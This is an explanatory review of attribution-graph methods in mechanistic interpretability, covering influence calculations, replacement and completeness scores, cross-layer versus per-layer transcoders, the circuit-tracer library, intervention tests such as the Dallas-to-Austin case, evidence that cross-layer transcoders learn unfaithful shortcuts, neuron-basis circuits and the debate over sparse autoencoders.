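A small example graph has one logit, two latents P and Q, a token E and an error node R. The logit receives 3 from P and 1 from Q. P receives 2 from E and 2 from R, while Q receives 1 from E. After normalisation, P provides 0.75 of the logit's input and Q provides 0.25, which are their influences. E provides half of P's input and all of Q's, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. R provides the other half of P's input, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

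The four influences add up to 2, so the 80% threshold is 1.6. P and E together reach 1.375, and adding R would bring the total to 1.75. The published pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is within the threshold, so it drops R. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the rule as keeping the smallest set that reaches the threshold, which would include R. One node hardly matters in a graph of thousands, but here the student needs R to see that half of P's input is unexplained.

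The pseudocode also has a mistake that students will notice if they copy it. It puts the logit weights on the right of B in the multiplication. Since the rows of B are targets, this computes the influence of the logits on other nodes, which is always zero. The weights need to be on the left, as in the paper's description of step 4. Students also have to exempt the logits from node pruning, because logits have no outgoing edges and their influence scores are therefore zero.

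Taking absolute values hides cancellation between nodes. If a latent receives +10 from one node and −9 from another, the two nearly cancel, but the algorithm gives them 53% and 47% of the influence. A high influence score therefore doesn't mean that a node pushed the model towards its answer.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through latents instead of error nodes. Researchers calculate the replacement score by adding up the influence of the tokens and the error nodes and taking the tokens' share, as Lindsey and colleagues explain. In the example this is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.375) = 0.625. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the score as the fraction of paths from the tokens to the logits that pass only through latents. Taken literally, that fraction would always be 100%, because no path from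 a token can enter an error node.

The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from tokens or latents, averaged over nodes with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the example, the logit has weight 1 and no input from errors, P has weight 0.75 and gets half its input from an error, and Q has weight 0.25 and no input from errors. The score is (1 + 0.375 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.81. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts the edge from P to the logit in full, even though half of P's input is unexplained.

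Pruned nodes have to count as errors. If a student deletes Q and renormalises, Q's contribution is ignored and the replacement score falls only to 0.5. Lindsey and colleagues instead add a deleted latent's output to the error node at the same layer and position. The logit then receives 3 from P and 1 from an error node, and the replacement score is 0.375.

For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues list the effect of different node thresholds:

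| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Training sparser transcoders also produces smaller graphs, but Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two methods works best. They recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

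The replacement score can get worse even when the output more closely matches the original model's. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that replacing the MLP layers with them would change the model's predictions less. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

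The simplest way to build a replacement model is to train a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of an MLP layer's output is therefore a sum over the latents of all layers up to that point:

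ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here a(k) holds the activations of the latents that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds their decoder directions for layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. An edge in the graph adds up everything the earlier latent writes between its own layer and the layer where the later latent reads.

CLTs give shorter paths because a model often repeats the same information over many layers. In many models the residual stream grows across layers, so a signal has to be amplified to remain noticeable. Per-layer transcoders need a new latent for each round of amplification, while one CLT latent can write to all those layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT graph reduced them all to latents in layer 1. For an analogy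 prompt of this kind, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 3.7 for per-layer transcoders and 2.3 for the CLT.

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", per-layer transcoders and the CLT had similar completeness scores (0.78 and 0.80), but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61. This makes sense, since errors can enter at every step of the longer per-layer paths. However, the CLT's shorter paths can also omit real computation. The per-layer graph for Copenhagen showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another over several layers, and if the original model does this too, the CLT graph leaves it out.

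The extra decoders make a CLT take more compute to train. With the same number of latents, a CLT has more decoder parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders by a factor of about half the number of layers, or roughly ten in a 20-layer model. All its layers also have to train together, whereas per-layer transcoders can train one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training on one Nvidia H100 processor would take about 210 hours for a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B. They still found that CLTs match or outperform per-layer transcoders given the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer latents.

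### Circuit-tracer

Anthropic released circuit-tracer as open-source software. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that the library handles every step after the transcoders are trained. It builds the replacement model, computes and prunes the graph, displays it, and runs interventions on latents. Computing a graph takes a single function call. By default, the graph includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those account for 95% of the probability.

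PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, on the main index of Python packages, lists these ready-made transcoders for version 0.5.0:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million latents |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes | No |

Gemma 3 requires a second backend, NNSight, which supports most models on Hugging Face but is slower and still experimental. The default backend uses HookedTransformer, the older TransformerLens class, which is due for removal, so students should check which versions work together.

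Google DeepMind released the Gemma 3 transcoders as part of Gemma Scope 2. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the versions with skip connections for attribution graphs, although Lindsey and colleagues had found that skip connections usually lowered replacement scores on GPT-2. The announcement also suggests using 16,000 latents per layer rather than 262,000 if compute is limited. ARENA planned to move its material from the 2024 release to these models.

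Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, which free Colab provides, and up to 40 GB for larger models. A model's transcoders often take up more space than the model itself, so the library loads their decoders from disk only as required. It also limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential latents by default. With this limit, attribution took seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter model.

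### Supernodes and the graph interface

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, many with nearly the same role. In the acronym example, three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters for this prompt. Researchers combine such latents into a supernode, mostly by hand, and treat it as one unit. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed.

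Neuronpedia's interface lets students do this in a browser. One pane shows the whole graph, another lists the strongest connections of the selected node, and a third shows the texts that activate it. In the fourth, students collect the nodes they consider important, name them and group them into supernodes. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced graphs for Qwen3-4B and the option to change latents from the interface. At the time, prompts could have at most 64 tokens. Students can also upload a graph they built themselves if they save it in Neuronpedia's format.

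When Neuronpedia computes replacement and completeness scores for these selections, it counts only the latents that the user has grouped, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which tries to automate the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own selections because they had left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that identify an addition problem as mathematics. A low score may therefore reflect what the student left out as well as what the transcoders missed.

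### What the hand-built version teaches

Circuit-tracer returns a finished graph, so its users can easily mistake the method's choices for facts about the model. Writing the code oneself makes these choices easier to recognize. The method freezes attention, so a missing edge between two latents doesn't rule out an effect, since one may influence the other by changing where a head attends. The error vectors guarantee that the graph agrees with the model's output.

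With the hand-built version, a student can also add up the edges into a latent and compare the total with its actual input, or change a pruning threshold and see which path disappears. These checks are useful even with the library, because its settings vary between examples. Hanna and colleagues use an edge threshold of 0.95 in their demonstration, while the default on PyPI is 0.98. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore differ even when the model and transcoders are the same.

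## Testing a circuit and judging its reliability

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To find out, researchers change some latents in the original model and check whether the rest of the computation responds as the graph implies. Ameisen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Group the latents into supernodes and label them.
2. Use the graph to predict what suppressing one supernode will do to the others and to the output.
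3. Multiply the activations in that supernode by a factor M, keeping the attention patterns from the original run.
4. Run the rest of the model and compare the result with the prediction.

In step 3, changing a latent's activation from f to Mf means adding (M − 1)fd to the model's activations, where d is the latent's decoder direction. With f = 3 and M = −1, the student adds −6d. Setting M to zero would remove only the part of a concept that the transcoder captured, so researchers often choose a negative M.

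Because each CLT latent writes to several layers, the researcher also has to choose a range of layers to change. Within that range, Ameisen and colleagues apply only their own change and don't let the MLP layers react to it. The model runs normally after that range.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found both mechanisms in the graph. One path runs from Dallas latents through Texas latents to latents that promote "Austin", and another bypasses the Texas latents. Latents for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "Austin".

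After settling on their labels and groups, the researchers suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group lowered the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals.

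They also swapped one state for another. They identified a group of California latents using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the more demanding test, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output "Sacramento". The swap doesn't rule out the shortcut, which can exist alongside the path through Texas. In the joint review from August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues report finding both routes in Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough for students to examine with circuit-tracer.

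In these experiments, latents inside the range of changed layers must respond as the graph predicts, because they receive only the direct effects that the graph already contains. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### When a prediction fails

Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph for "calc: 36+59=", in which some latents track the final digits and others the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for a first number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a second number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The results supported the separation between final digits and size, but not the more exact explanation.

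A failed prediction may come from a wrong label. In the addition study, the researchers first labelled a latent "sums ending in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct the label by running all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100, but such an exhaustive check isn't possible for ordinary language. Labels can also be too broad. In a test of twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single latent was active on all of them, so a latent labelled "say 'during'" probably represents something narrower.

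The graph may also lack a path because it leaves out inactive latents, in addition to the gaps left by frozen attention and error nodes. For example, familiar names such as Michael Jordan switch off Claude's "can't answer" latents. A graph for a question about Jordan does not show these latents, so a student could not predict from it that suppressing the Jordan latents might switch them back on. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

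If two paths can each produce the answer, suppressing one may change the output little even though the model uses both, because the other can compensate. In the Dallas case, the shortcut could keep "Austin" likely after the Texas latents are suppressed.

The intervention may be too strong. A large negative factor creates activations that never occur in normal use, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Students can check for this by trying several strengths and making equally large changes to unrelated latents. If changing the unrelated latents has the same effect, the result is weak evidence for the circuit.

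Ameisen and colleagues also found, across many latents, a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the earlier latent. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The two models diverged considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than single steps.

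The published case studies are also favourable examples. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Recovering a known mechanism

Another kind of test uses a task that researchers have already explained by other means. One example is the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced to neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines the same behaviour with a CLT of about 590,000 latents.

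Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the latents with the strongest edges to the ten most likely tokens. They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each latent directly raised or lowered every possible ending.

The CLT did find relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the original study. The latent with the strongest edge to "18" activates in ordinary text before the later year in a list of dates, even when the year is in Roman numerals. But its direct effect on the output hardly depends on the starting year. It favours endings above 60, so it would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another latent affected the output only when the starting year was 11, so it acts more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison.

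Some influential latents seemed wrong for the task. One promoted small numbers when the starting year was below 27. Another promoted even endings after odd starting years. In ordinary text, that latent activated before the second half of a contrasting pair such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire chose all these latents from a single prompt, which may explain some of the messy results. The latents that Dunefsky and colleagues selected with 100 prompts behaved more like a comparison. Goodfire also looked at each latent's direct effect in isolation, which misses how latents combine.

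The joint review attributes the narrow latents to how sparse transcoders are trained, and it reports a similar mismatch for addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show lookup tables for combinations of digits. In both cases, the transcoder may reproduce the right answers while obscuring the general rule.

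### The right output by a different mechanism

Different algorithms can sort the same list, and a transcoder can likewise match an MLP layer's outputs without computing them in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the true mechanism is known exactly. The model takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

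yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost perfectly. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one point, p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activates on p and outputs p, although the model does nothing special with that point. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active latent than for three.

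Suppose the new latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.8 and no other latent is active, the transcoder gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), while the model gives (0.8, 1, 1). A graph built on this transcoder would wrongly show the first input affecting all three outputs.

Olah tried penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. In this example, the model's table for the first three positions has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's has 1s everywhere. The penalty removed the false latent but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the model's Jacobian perfectly,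 since superposition blurs that Jacobian.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies a problem specific to CLTs: they can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer works out the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether both are true. Without that neuron, the network cannot produce the answer.

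They trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a latent in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The CLT's circuit therefore runs straight from the inputs to the answer and omits the second step, which per-layer transcoders did recover.

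The training penalty favours the shortcut. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new latent there adds more. Anthropic's penalty uses the length of the single long vector formed by joining a latent's decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have length 2 when joined, but if they belonged to four separate latents, their lengths would add up to 4.

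In real language models, the evidence is indirect. A CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. On dozens of prompts, nearly all of the contributions to the top logit from a CLT for Gemma 2 2B came from the first two layers. Even a faithful CLT should show some concentration in early layers, since it represents a repeated signal once, where it first appears.

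The MIT software licence is a more telling case. Gemma 2 2B continues its phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell", and the per-layer graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT graph had no such latents, which suggested that the model had only memorised the text. Nobody knows the true circuit, but the intervention is good evidence that the general verb latents contribute to the prediction.

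Readers of an early version questioned whether one missing latent shows a systematic bias. One argued that a difference between the CLT's internal route and the model's matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers answered that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input, and that a CLT is supposed to reveal which one the model uses. Another reader had already tried one of the researchers' proposed remedies, penalising each layer's decoder length separately, on CLTs for Qwen-3, and found that it made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers.

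If CLTs tend to skip steps, an intermediate step that appears in a CLT graph, such as Texas, is more credible than a shortcut around it. The direct path from Dallas to Austin could be real or partly a product of the CLT. Comparing the graph with one from per-layer transcoders can reveal paths like this, but only interventions in the original model can help determine which explanation is right.

### Circuits made of neurons

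Researchers can avoid an unfaithful dictionary by building circuits from the model's own neurons. Marks and colleagues found that neuron circuits needed far more nodes than SAE circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues trace this gap to how earlier researchers defined neurons and calculated attributions.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes many neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations before this mixing, which made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller on Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement tasks. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that freezes the nonlinear parts of the model and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

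One test sets everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains. The other removes the circuit to see whether the preference disappears. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, matching circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. These tests measure behaviour, so they do not prove that every connection in the circuit is right.

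The connections were less compact. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to retain over 80% of the preference.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had used. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

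These results weaken the claim that circuit research needs SAEs. Neurons require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But 257 neurons are too many for a person to interpret easily, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs better ways to group and describe them. They also did not compare neurons with CLTs on the same model. Ameisen and colleagues had found CLTs better than neurons, but their comparison discarded weakly active neurons instead of selecting neurons by attribution. Any new dictionary method should now have to beat a properly chosen set of neurons.

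### The dispute over SAE research

Doubts about SAEs extend beyond circuits. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, did better than SAEs on prompts unlike the training examples. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs and transcoders.

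Probes require someone to know in advance what to look for. The main argument for continuing to use SAEs is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to test. The joint review, whose authors include Google DeepMind researchers, treats SAEs and attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses to follow up with probes and interventions. It also lists ways of forming hypotheses that take less effort, such as reading a model's written reasoning or varying the prompt. On this view, a circuit is useful if it suggests something those methods would have missed.

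Anthropic was still using SAEs for safety work in mid-2026. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how its researchers look for active latents in transcripts of worrying behaviour, including latents for distress or awareness of being evaluated. They then use these latents to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. The work remains unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

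One remedy Anthropic is exploring is to train an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. A language model judge picked the resulting latents as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. However, they were less useful for identifying a turn among ten candidates, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary SAE latents.

Other groups are trying to work without a separate dictionary. Transluce works with neurons, and OpenAI researchers have trained small models whose weights are mostly zero, so that the circuits are simpler from the start. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for SAEs, and the main groups now treat them as one tool among several.

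One participant in ARENA 8.0 raised the same doubts, asking whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability given the industry's changing priorities. But ARENA reports that the interpretability week was the most popular part of the programme, the favourite of 9 of the 26 participants.
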